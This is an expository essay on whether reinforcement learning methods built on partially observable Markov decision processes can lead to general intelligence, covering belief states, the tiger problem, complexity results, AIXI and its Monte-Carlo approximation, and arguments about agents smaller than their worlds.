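# Are Narrow Reinforcement Learning Methods Built on Partially Observable Models a Dead End for General Intelligence?

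## What a partially observable model is, and what "narrow" and "dead end" mean

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that has to act without seeing the full state of its world. For example, a robot may have a map of a building but not know which corridor it is in. According to software documentation on R-universe, a repository for the statistics language R, Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, operations researchers coined the acronym, and Leslie Kaelbling and Michael Littman later adapted the model for artificial intelligence.

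Researchers disagree about whether methods built on such models can lead to general intelligence, the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including ones the designer did not foresee. Critics argue that someone has to write a new model for every task, whereas a general agent would have to work out for itself how to encode what it sees. Defenders reply that every general agent faces partial observability, however it is built, and that approximate methods for handling it work on large problems. The two sides often use "POMDP", "narrow" and "dead end" in different senses, and a claim that is plausible in one sense can be false in another.

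"General intelligence" is also hard to define in practice, so experimenters tend to use a fixed collection of tasks instead. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, offered an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games for evaluating general, domain-independent AI. Good scores across such a collection are evidence of breadth, but weaker evidence of how a method would perform on unforeseen tasks, since the experimenters know the games in advance.

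### From reinforcement learning to hidden states

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Over time it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. No teacher supplies the correct action, and the reward for a good choice may arrive many steps later.

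The standard mathematical model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees a state that contains everything relevant to predicting what follows. Whether a state meets this condition, called the Markov property, depends on what the modeller includes in it. Predicting where a thrown ball will be next, for example, requires its velocity as well as its position. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) treats the Markov property as a feature of the model, not of the system modelled. If the future depends on the last few states, a modeller can recover the property by combining those states into one larger state, though this makes the model bigger.

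An MDP allows plenty of uncertainty about what an action will do, but none about where the agent is now. Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Leslie Kaelbling*, that this makes it a poor model for most problems, because in most problems the agent does not know the state. The POMDP drops the assumption. In the notation of Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, it consists of seven items, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ):

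- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- O is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- Z(o|s′,a) is the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′.
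- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The first four items and the discount factor make up an ordinary MDP. O and Z describe the agent's imperfect view of it. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. A discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5% chance that the run will end after each step.

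An agent that responds only to its latest observation will do badly in many such problems. In a building it would take the same action in every corridor that looks alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, conclude that effective behaviour requires memory, and they give the agent a belief state: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′ by the rule

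b′(s′) ∝ Z(o|s′,a) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how likely the agent is to end up in s′, by adding up the chances that the action led there from each state the agent might have been in. Z then weights that prediction by how well s′ accounts for what the agent observed. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent finishes by rescaling the numbers to sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts out assigning probability one third to each of the three non-goal squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from left to right, are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves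 east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think that it is at the far right end and should turn round, even though the squares it has seen all look the same.

A correctly computed belief state contains all the information in the agent's history about the current state. The agent can therefore discard the history and treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP. This approach is difficult because beliefs vary continuously, so even a world with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs.

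### The tiger problem

The best-known small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two states. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent may instead listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again for the next round.

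With no information, opening either door has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5 for each side. The weighting step multiplies 0.5 by 0.85 for the left and by 0.15 for the right, and rescaling gives 0.85 and 0.15. The right-hand door is now the better choice, but opening it has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should leave both doors shut even though it is 85% sure where the tiger is. A second sound from the left raises the belief to about 0.97, which makes opening the right-hand door worthwhile.

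| Lead of one side over the other, in sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Only the difference between the number of sounds heard from the left and from the right matters, since a sound from one side exactly cancels a sound from the other. When the agent has only one action remaining, it should listen if its belief is between 0.10 and 0.90 and open a door outside that range. Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent that plays indefinitely should keep listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

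Listening brings no direct reward and doesn't change what is behind the doors. It is useful only because it changes the agent's belief. Opening a door after one sound yields −7.5 on average, so a single act of listening is worthwhile only because it makes a later one decisive. Following the rule, the agent listens about 2.7 times per round on average and nets about +4.0. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the net gain per round to about 5.2, but the rounds would be longer and, without discounting, the gain per step would fall from about 1.08 to 0.98. A POMDP handles this trade-off with no separate machinery for curiosity or caution, because it treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way. The right amount of listening also depends heavily on the numbers. For example, if hearing is correct only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead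 of five.

### Planning, learning and what the agent remembers

That rule came from planning, which means computing what to do from a model of the task rather than learning it by trial. Kaelbling and colleagues assume from the outset a complete and correct model of how the world behaves and which outcomes are rewarded. In the tiger problem, the planner is given the 85% listening accuracy, the reward of 10 and the penalty of 100 before the first sound.

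The agent often starts without a full model. Hasinoff (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State*, distinguishes three situations: the designer has the full model, the designer has only a simulator that can generate experience without a complete account of the probabilities, or the agent has only its own interactions with the world to learn from. The last situation is the main motivation for RL. An RL agent may still build a model from its experience and plan with it, so one system can both learn and plan.

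An agent's knowledge of the model limits how it can represent the past. Every agent needs a representation, an internal encoding of its observations and history that it uses to predict and choose. Kevin Murphy's *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* lists the options: the latest observation alone, a window of recent observations, a tree that looks further back where that helps, a finite-state machine, a recurrent neural network (a network that feeds its earlier activity back into itself), or a belief state. Only the belief state requires the agent to know the model, since its update rule uses T and Z. In *Approximate information state for partially observed systems*, Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) conclude that belief states suit planning well but online RL poorly, because an agent without the model cannot compute its belief.

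An agent does not always need the belief state, either. In the tiger problem, it can act optimally by tracking which side it has heard the tiger on more often, and by how many times, without calculating probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues extract this counter automatically from the solved model. A learned representation, by contrast, develops through training, without a designer to specify it or a solved model to extract it from. Much of the dispute is about whether a general agent needs learned representations and how it could acquire them.

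### What "POMDP" refers to

People use "POMDP" for a kind of problem, for a class of models and for a family of algorithms.

Describing a problem as a POMDP assumes little more than that the world has a state, the agent sees only part of it, and the agent's actions have consequences. In *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, Joelle Pineau and colleagues call the POMDP possibly the most general representation for planning under uncertainty by a single agent. Kaelbling used the term in this sense on the Lex Fridman Podcast when discussing people who avoid POMDPs because they are intractable. She found that reason odd: "the problem you have to solve is the problem you have to solve". In her view, describing a task as a POMDP does not make it harder, and it shows where approximations are needed.

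"POMDP" often refers more specifically to a table that lists the states and gives the probabilities of moving between them. Kaelbling and colleagues describe listing states one by one as a weakness of their 1998 methods. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no facts about an office make 1,024 states, and thirty make over a billion. Boutilier and colleagues survey more compact models that describe states by their features, although the designer must still choose those features. The definition of a POMDP also doesn't require a finite list of states. Vértes and Sahani, for example, work with continuous states. In *Example where a POMDP is not the natural dynamical model?*, a question to a mailing list on general AI, Ortega (2014) reports a common view that every environment reduces to a POMDP if the number of states may be infinite. He suspects that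 this reduction misses the point, and gives predicting the next prime number as a task for which the model seems unnatural.

The algorithms take such a model and compute a policy. An exact algorithm compares conditional plans, which specify a first action and what to do next after each possible observation. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 27 plans of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and over 14 million of four. Most of these plans are never the best choice whatever the agent believes (only five of the two-step plans ever are), and good algorithms avoid generating them. Even so, the exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues introduced became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and Hasinoff put the limit for the best exact algorithms at a few dozen states. The general problem with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, as lecture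 slides from the University of Edinburgh note, so no algorithm can solve every case. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, and by 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues had a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

Some apparent disagreements result from these differences in usage. Joel Veness, one of the creators of the Atari test, replied to Ortega that the POMDP works well only for known environments with limited sensors and a known distribution over starting states. He objects to the POMDP as a working model for an agent that has yet to learn about its environment, while Kaelbling defends it as a description of the problem the agent faces, so both can be right.

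### What "narrow" refers to

A method is narrow if its model, reward or training must be redone for each new task. Fixing one of these three may not help with the others.

One kind of narrow model is written by hand for a single task. Examples are the tiger model and the models that Boutilier and colleagues attribute to operations research, where an analyst decides which features of a problem to ignore. It takes the analyst's skill to make such a model small enough to solve, and the analyst has to do this again for the next problem.

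A method can also be narrow because it trains from scratch on one task. The Deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's system of 2013–2015, learned Atari games from screen pixels and the score, without a hand-written model of any game. But DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game, so the learning procedure was more general than the players it produced.

The last is a model with a fixed, finite set of states, which limits the patterns an agent can represent no matter how long it trains. Several people who replied to Ortega had this limit in mind.

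These properties do not always occur together in practice. Engineers have long tracked a robot's position with the Kalman filter, which maintains a running estimate of a continuous quantity together with its uncertainty. Its model is typically hand-written, but its states do not form a finite list. Utile distinction memory, an older RL method that Hasinoff reviews, builds a finite machine from the agent's own experience, splitting a state in two when the split improves the prediction of reward. It has finitely many states at any moment, but no designer lists them. Evidence that hand-written models do not carry over to new tasks is therefore not evidence against utile distinction memory, and still less against DQN.

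### What "dead end" refers to

On the scaling reading, a method is a dead end if more computing power, more data and larger versions of it will not produce general intelligence. On the contribution reading, it is a dead end if it provides no component, training procedure or useful way of posing the problem to whatever does produce general intelligence.

The contribution reading is the stronger claim, because a method that has nothing to contribute to general intelligence will not reach it by scaling either. But a method that stalls on its own can still supply a working part of a larger system. The two claims also need different evidence. Limits on what a class of models can represent, or results that level off as training grows, are evidence about whether scaling will work. The contribution reading is very hard to establish, since nobody can inspect a system that does not yet exist, but a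 single indispensable part from such a method would refute it.

The case against hand-specified models relies on the scaling reading of "dead end", and on "narrow" meaning a hand-written model or a finite set of states. To succeed, it does not have to show that keeping track of uncertainty is useless. Defenders of partial observability mainly answer the contribution reading, and they use "POMDP" as the name of a problem. To answer the scaling reading too, they need the claim that approximate algorithms keep working as problems grow.

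The argument that a general agent must learn its own representations is again about scaling. It is compatible with agents that learn POMDP-like models from data. Kaelbling and colleagues raised that possibility when they noted that their paper did not cover how an agent acquires its model. Disputes over Atari agents and over transfer to new tasks concern agents trained from scratch on one task, and whether more training of that kind yields competence outside that task. The contribution reading applies again, this time to RL itself, in the view that representations must come before reward, through pretraining (training a network to predict large amounts of data before any particular task). Supporters of that view still have to settle how much learning from reward adds if prediction supplies most of what an agent needs to know.

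## The case that hand-specified models cannot lead to general intelligence

Most of the case against hand-specified models appears in a November 2014 exchange on the MAGIC mailing list, which began with a question from Pedro Ortega. The most general model of an environment is arguably a controllable stochastic process, meaning any rule, such as a computer program with access to random numbers, that takes in an agent's actions and produces observations. Ortega also raised the possibility that researchers in control theory and RL adopted POMDPs instead mainly for historical reasons, because Richard Bellman's original approach used MDPs.

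A model can be standard for historical reasons and still be the right one, so this suggestion alone is weak evidence against it. The critics need examples of what the model does badly, and three people on the list offered some.

### The replies to Ortega

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that POMDPs generally cannot express functions or subroutines, the pieces of logic that many situations share. The shortest program that generalises from a list of prime numbers would include a function for multiplying integers and use it repeatedly. A list of states with the probabilities of moving between them cannot express such a function.

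A contributor who signed as Laurent wrote that a finite POMDP is basically a hidden Markov model with actions added. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random and produces observations. He said this similarity puts finite POMDPs on the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. He gave two tasks that a solver for finite POMDPs cannot learn in general: taking the action UP as many times as it has seen GREEN, and repeating a pattern of any length in reverse.

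Joel Veness was more concerned with what the model is useful for. Besides his three conditions (a known environment, limited sensors and a known starting distribution), he gave Atari games as an example where the model does not help. An Atari agent has no list of the game's hidden states. Such a list exists in principle, because the console had only 128 bytes of working memory, but it could have as many as 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, and DQN learned to play without it.

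Veness also rejected a common way round his first condition, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the designer treats the unknown parts of the model as further hidden state. For example, an agent in the tiger problem that did not know how accurate its hearing was could keep a belief about the accuracy as well as about where the tiger is. The designer then has to supply a range of possible models with a probability for each, which is less demanding than supplying the correct one. Veness preferred to start from the controllable stochastic process, as Marcus Hutter had defined it, because its weaker assumptions leave more freedom in how to model the environment.

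### Counting the green lights

In Laurent's first task, a light flashes GREEN or RED for a while, a bell rings, and the agent must then press UP exactly as many times as it saw GREEN. To predict which presses will earn a reward, a finite model needs one state for each possible count from 0 to N, and another set for the number of presses remaining after the bell. With N = 1,000, this makes about 2,000 states. A program needs a single 10-bit counter and two instructions: add one for each GREEN and subtract one for each UP.

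The program and the list of states remember the same things, but they differ in how much someone has to write down and how much an agent has to learn. Doubling N doubles the list, but it adds only one bit to the program's counter and leaves the instructions unchanged. If an agent fills in the list from experience and has practised with up to 20 green lights, it has learned nothing about the entry for 21, because the list doesn't connect the step from 19 to 20 with the step from 20 to 21. An agent that has found the instruction "add one" can handle 21 without more practice.

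The reversal task requires a much longer list of states. A pattern of up to 20 lights in two colours can take 2,097,151 forms, and the model needs a separate state for each. A program can store the same pattern in a stack of 20 bits and read it back from the top.

Partial observability causes neither failure. The agent sees every light, so with a correct model it would always be certain of the count. A fully observed MDP written as a list would need just as many states.

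Laurent accepted that a solver could learn every case up to a fixed limit, though very inefficiently. Hibbard replied that a memory bound and data inefficiency are separate faults. A program with a 10-bit counter also has a memory bound and fails at the 1,024th green light. Below that limit, it represents the task efficiently. The inefficiency appears when someone translates the program into a set of states and transition probabilities.

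Hibbard's distinction matters because every physical agent has limited memory. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and proposes 10¹²⁴ bits as a limit that would remain safe for a trillion years. If finite memory ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too. The data inefficiency comes only from listing the states, since a model with n bits of memory needs 2ⁿ of them.

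### What survives if the states are infinite

A POMDP can have infinitely many states. In the light game, the state could be any whole number, with GREEN adding one and UP subtracting one. This transition rule fits on one line and works for any count, however large. In his closing message to the list, Ortega wrote that he had considered an argument from the Chomsky hierarchy himself, but did not know where a model with infinitely many states belonged in it.

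Later work suggests that POMDPs belong at the top. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies environments that can run any computer program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. It proves that an agent inside such an environment faces a POMDP with a countably infinite set of states. POMDPs of this size can therefore contain any computation, including one that finds the next prime.

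A modeller who allows infinitely many states can make any environment Markov by defining the state as everything that has happened so far. But then no state ever occurs twice, so an agent that learns about each state separately never learns anything it can reuse. Calling the environment a POMDP is then correct but doesn't help the agent, which still has to find a short rule, like "add one", that covers many states at once.

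The expressiveness argument therefore succeeds against finite models written out state by state, and it gives good reason to think that such models will not grow into general intelligence. It fails against POMDPs as a class of problem. Models that describe transitions with a program, a set of features or a neural network can be POMDPs and still share logic between states, so the argument applies to them only if a person has to write each one.

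Hibbard's own proposal is to model the environment with a program whose memory is fixed in advance. He gives each program q a prior probability of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. Given a history h, the agent adopts the program with the highest value of

P(h|q) · 2^(−|q|)

where P(h|q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h. Hibbard proves that an agent can find this program in finite time. A program that merely recites the observed history always exists, and if it is n bits long, no program longer than n bits can score higher, so the agent needs to check only those of n bits or fewer. If n is 100, however, there may be more than 10³⁰ of them. Hibbard accepts that the search takes exponential time and is not practical for learning models. His proposal can express the rule for counting green lights, but it offers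 no affordable way to find it.

### The cost of exact solutions

A second criticism is that even a correct model can take too much memory to use. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible states, and a belief has to assign a probability to each. At four bytes per probability, the belief takes up about 4.3 gigabytes. The full table of transition probabilities for a single action has an entry for every pair of states, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ entries. Ten more features would make the belief about a thousand times larger and the table about a million times larger.

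Designers can avoid some of this. Most transitions are usually impossible, so most entries in the table are zero. If the thirty features were independent, thirty probabilities would describe the whole belief, but observations tend to make the features dependent. For example, a robot that hears a noise coming from one of two rooms can no longer estimate who is in the first room separately from who is in the second.

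Choosing actions is harder than tracking the state, and there are formal results on how hard it is. Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input size. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows as a polynomial, but may need exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems outside P, though nearly all specialists believe it does.

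Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that computing an optimal policy for a fully observed MDP is P-complete, whether the number of steps is finite or infinite. With partially observed states and a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which they note makes a polynomial-time solution even less likely than for NP-complete problems.

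Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that planning in POMDPs is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether a policy exists that reaches a given level of expected reward. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, their result holds under all the main ways of adding up rewards, even for agents that observe nothing.

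Both results concern exact answers in the worst case. The undecidable question is whether some policy reaches an exact threshold, but when rewards are discounted, an approximate answer can always be computed. Suppose no reward or penalty exceeds 100 points and the discount factor is 0.95. Everything after the first n steps can then change the total by at most 0.95ⁿ × 100/(1 − 0.95) points, which falls below one point at n = 149. A planner that looks 149 steps ahead can therefore calculate the best policy's value to within a point. That calculation is a finite problem of the kind the 1987 result covers, so it may still take far too long.

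How long it takes to solve a POMDP depends on the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, lecture slides by Abel and Herrmann (2025) for the University of Edinburgh, describes a class of "weakly revealing" POMDPs, studied by Jin and colleagues, which lies between MDPs and the hardest POMDPs. Restricting the agent to policies with a short description also helps somewhat. Finding the best such policy is NP^PP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. Problems in NP^PP are no harder than those in PSPACE and probably easier, though still very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes that worst-case results alone cannot settle whether RL is viable as a framework for decisions under uncertainty, because much depends on how the designer represents the task and what feedback the environment provides. Defenders of POMDP-based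 methods do not count intractability as an objection and point to approximate planners such as POMCP.

The complexity results are also a problem for the critics. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports in its abstract that if a very succinct description replaces the list of states, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of that description. A program is about as succinct as a description can be. An agent that replaces its billion-state table with a 50-line program has much less to write and learn, but choosing the best action is no easier. The complexity argument therefore counts against exact optimal planning in general and does little to favour Hibbard's programs over POMDPs.

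### Predicting from the whole history

The alternative that Veness recommended makes no mention of states. An environment, in Hutter's definition, assigns a probability to each sequence of observations and rewards, given the actions the agent takes. The only constraint is that an action cannot affect what the agent observed earlier. Hutter's agent, AIXI, assumes that some computer program generates its observations and rewards, and it considers every such program. At step t it chooses the action

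a_t = argmax Σ … max Σ [r_t + … + r_(t+m)] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Read from the right, the formula has three parts:

- The last sum runs over every program q that reproduces the agent's history so far and then generates a particular future. Each counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight.
- The bracket adds up the rewards in that future, as far ahead as step t + m.
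- The alternating "max" and "Σ" look ahead step by step. At each step the agent assumes that it will take the best available action, and it averages over what it might then observe.

AIXI would handle the green lights well because it gives shorter programs more weight. A program that lists the correct response for each count gets longer as the list grows, while a program with a counter does not, so the program with the counter soon has nearly all the weight among programs that fit the history. AIXI would then predict correctly for counts it had never seen.

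Hutter also proved a general bound on AIXI's prediction errors. If the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long, AIXI's expected squared prediction errors sum to at most K × ln 2 over its whole life. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693 however long the agent runs, so its errors must eventually become very small.

No computer can run AIXI, because its sum covers every possible program and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. The paper's practical agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both halves of the formula with approximations that a computer can run.

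It turns every observation and reward into bits and predicts them one at a time, using prediction suffix trees rather than all programs. A suffix tree uses the most recent bits, more of them in some cases than in others, to give a probability that the next bit is 1. If those bits have previously been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimate is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 0.875.

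The agent can average over every tree up to a maximum depth D using context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression that gives simpler trees more weight. At each point in the tree, half the weight goes to the prediction made from the bits seen so far and half to the predictions made by looking one bit further back. Averaging over the trees one by one would take time proportional to 2^(2^D), which is over four billion when D is 5. CTW gets the same answer in time proportional to D.

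For planning, the agent samples futures instead of examining all of them. Each simulation goes through four steps:

1. Starting from the current history, the agent follows its search tree of possible futures, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch.
3. It continues with random actions to a fixed horizon, drawing each observation and reward from its learned model.
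4. It uses the total reward to update its estimate for every action along the path.

After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, it takes the action with the best estimate.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems from the POMDP literature and on some simple games, without giving it a model of any of them. The table shows the resources it needed to come close to optimal play on six tasks and the reward it then received over 5,000 test steps.

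| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four squares | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

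The tiger result is the most informative because the optimal policy is known and earns about 1.08 points per step. MC-AIXI-CTW earned 1.12, a difference within chance variation. It learned the accuracy and value of listening from experience, but needed 25,000 steps of practice and more than ten seconds of computing per decision on a problem that a planner given the model solves easily.

In the extended tiger problem, the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated and can open a door only after standing up, so it has to plan a longer sequence of actions. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tries each action and then plays at random, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On most of the other tasks, the simpler method did about as well as the tree search. They attribute this to their choice of modest tests, in which learning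 an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

Their largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, far too many for a designer to list. The agent did not know the layout of the maze and received 16 bits per step about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score improved with more experience and more simulations. These results are good evidence that an agent can do without a hand-written model in a large, partially observable world, but weaker evidence that the method leads to general intelligence.

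One reason for doubt is that MC-AIXI-CTW would fail Laurent's test. Its deepest trees in the experiments covered the last 96 bits. If each step of the light game took four bits, the agent would forget any light that flashed more than 24 steps earlier. Even within that window, it would have to learn many patterns of lights separately, because a suffix tree has no counter. Veness and colleagues argue that the agent approaches optimal play in environments with fixed rules where the last n steps determine the odds of what comes next and no mistake is permanent. They also prove that a finite MDP can model any such environment. To make AIXI computable, they gave up the expressive power that was the main reason to prefer AIXI to a finite POMDP.

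Veness and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to expect MC-AIXI-CTW to cope with real-world images or audio. In theory, AIXI explores whenever the information is worth getting, but a practical agent cannot look far enough ahead to see the benefit, so they had to make it take random actions while it learned. They set the depth of the trees, the planning horizon and the rate of exploration separately for each task. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids the narrowness of a hand-written model, but people still have to tune and retrain it for each problem.

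### Agents that are smaller than their worlds

Researchers have since questioned the assumptions shared by both sides of the 2014 exchange. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has concentrated on modelling environments and neglected agents, a habit they call the "environment spotlight". The MDP and the POMDP are standard mathematical models of an environment, but there is no comparable model of an agent. Q-learning, for example, is one algorithm an agent might use, but it does not define what an agent is in general. Researchers therefore lack a good language for questions about an agent's limited memory or the boundary between an agent and its environment.

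Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. The MDP encourages this view because every MDP has an optimal policy to find. They would prefer to study agents that keep adapting. Third, they want researchers to be more cautious about assuming that all goals amount to maximising a reward, because a single number cannot express some preferences, such as those between things a person considers incomparable.

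This is milder than the claim that POMDPs are a dead end. Abel and colleagues consider RL a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, want to keep MDPs as an important special case, and acknowledge that "dogma" sounds more negative than they intend. Their argument implies that a better model of the environment, however expressive, would leave out something important about general agents, but it does not show that anyone should abandon existing models.

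The big world hypothesis gives a more direct reason to doubt hand-specified models. As quoted by Abel and Herrmann, Javed and Sutton (2024) hold that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent cannot store a complete model of its world, even if a designer could write one. It may also lack the capacity to represent the best fixed policy, in which case it does better to keep adjusting to the part of the world it currently faces.

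*Embedded Agency* (2019) also argues that an agent that is part of its own environment must be smaller than that environment, so it cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, so it breaks down if the agent cannot store even one correct description of the world.

A big world is as much of a problem for AIXI, the critics' preferred theory, as it is for the hand-written POMDP. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), AIXI succeeds by assuming that the true world is among its hypotheses and that it can update its beliefs perfectly. An agent inside its world has further problems that better approximations would not solve, such as how to model a world that contains the agent itself.

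Javed and Sutton's hypothesis covers many problems, while Lewandowski and colleagues aim for a version that holds for every agent. In their setting, the environment runs the agent as part of its own computation, so the environment always has more capacity, however large the agent becomes. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits how well it can keep adapting. They also tested learning systems on a task that rewards an agent for continually finding new experiences it can learn to predict. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind most modern AI, struggled to keep this up, while deep linear networks, which are much less expressive, did better as they grew. The task is artificial, so the result may not carry over to ordinary tasks, but it suggests that replacing a designer's model with a large learned network does not automatically solve the problem of a world that exceeds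 the agent's capacity.

Being small does not necessarily prevent an agent from doing well, either. Abel and Herrmann describe a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that bounds how much worse a simple agent, using a limited form of Q-learning in a complex environment, can do than the best unlimited agent. The bound depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. The simple agent has no model of the whole environment and keeps no belief about its hidden state.

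*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, starts from the premise that a small agent in a large world has to discard most of what it observes and keep what matters for its choices. Majeed argues that traditional approaches to AI are insufficient for general intelligence because the real world changes, an agent cannot return to its past, and the latest observation does not contain everything relevant. Like Veness, he begins with the whole history, but he then maps histories onto a much smaller set of abstract states and plans with those. The critics' own framework therefore also uses states, as summaries of the agent's experience. Majeed shows that agents with suitable mappings can act optimally in a very large set of environments. Most of his guarantees assume that the agent already has such a mapping, and he offers only preliminary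 ideas about how it could learn one.

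## The case that partial observability is the right problem to work on

Neither AIXI nor exact POMDP planning can run on a real computer at any useful scale, so a working agent has to rely on approximations. Kaelbling's defence of POMDPs starts from this need to approximate. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described a formal model as a stance that a designer takes towards a problem. She said the world itself "is not anything", neither an MDP nor a POMDP. A designer treats some aspect of it as if it were one, which makes certain algorithms available. On this view, a POMDP can be a clumsy model of the prime numbers and still be a good model for a robot looking for a fork in a sink full of dishes.

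Kaelbling thinks of the agent as controlling its own beliefs as well as the world. The agent in the tiger problem does this when it listens. A driver who glances over her shoulder makes the same kind of choice, because she briefly gives up her view of the road ahead to see what is behind her. But Kaelbling does not think every problem needs such reasoning. Chess has no hidden state, and a self-driving car whose laser sensors run all the time never has to decide whether to look.

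### Intractability and approximation

Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) noted in *SARSOP*, a paper on a faster planner, that roboticists often avoided POMDPs because solving them took too much computation. If the difficulty comes from the problem, as Kaelbling insists, changing the model does not remove it. Modeling a robot's task as an MDP is a drastic approximation because it assumes that the robot always knows where it is, even though its sensors have not improved. Kaelbling, who likes to say that she is interested in doing "a very bad job of very big problems", prefers to write down the full problem, however hopeless, and then simplify it step by step until a computer can handle it.

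This is a good answer to people who think that avoiding the formalism avoids the difficulty, but a weaker one to Veness, whose Atari example was an agent that plays well even though nobody wrote down the hidden states. Kaelbling also acknowledged that the field lacks a good theory of approximate solutions to very hard problems. She would like to know in advance what an algorithm will deliver, instead of running it and getting a number like 6.7.

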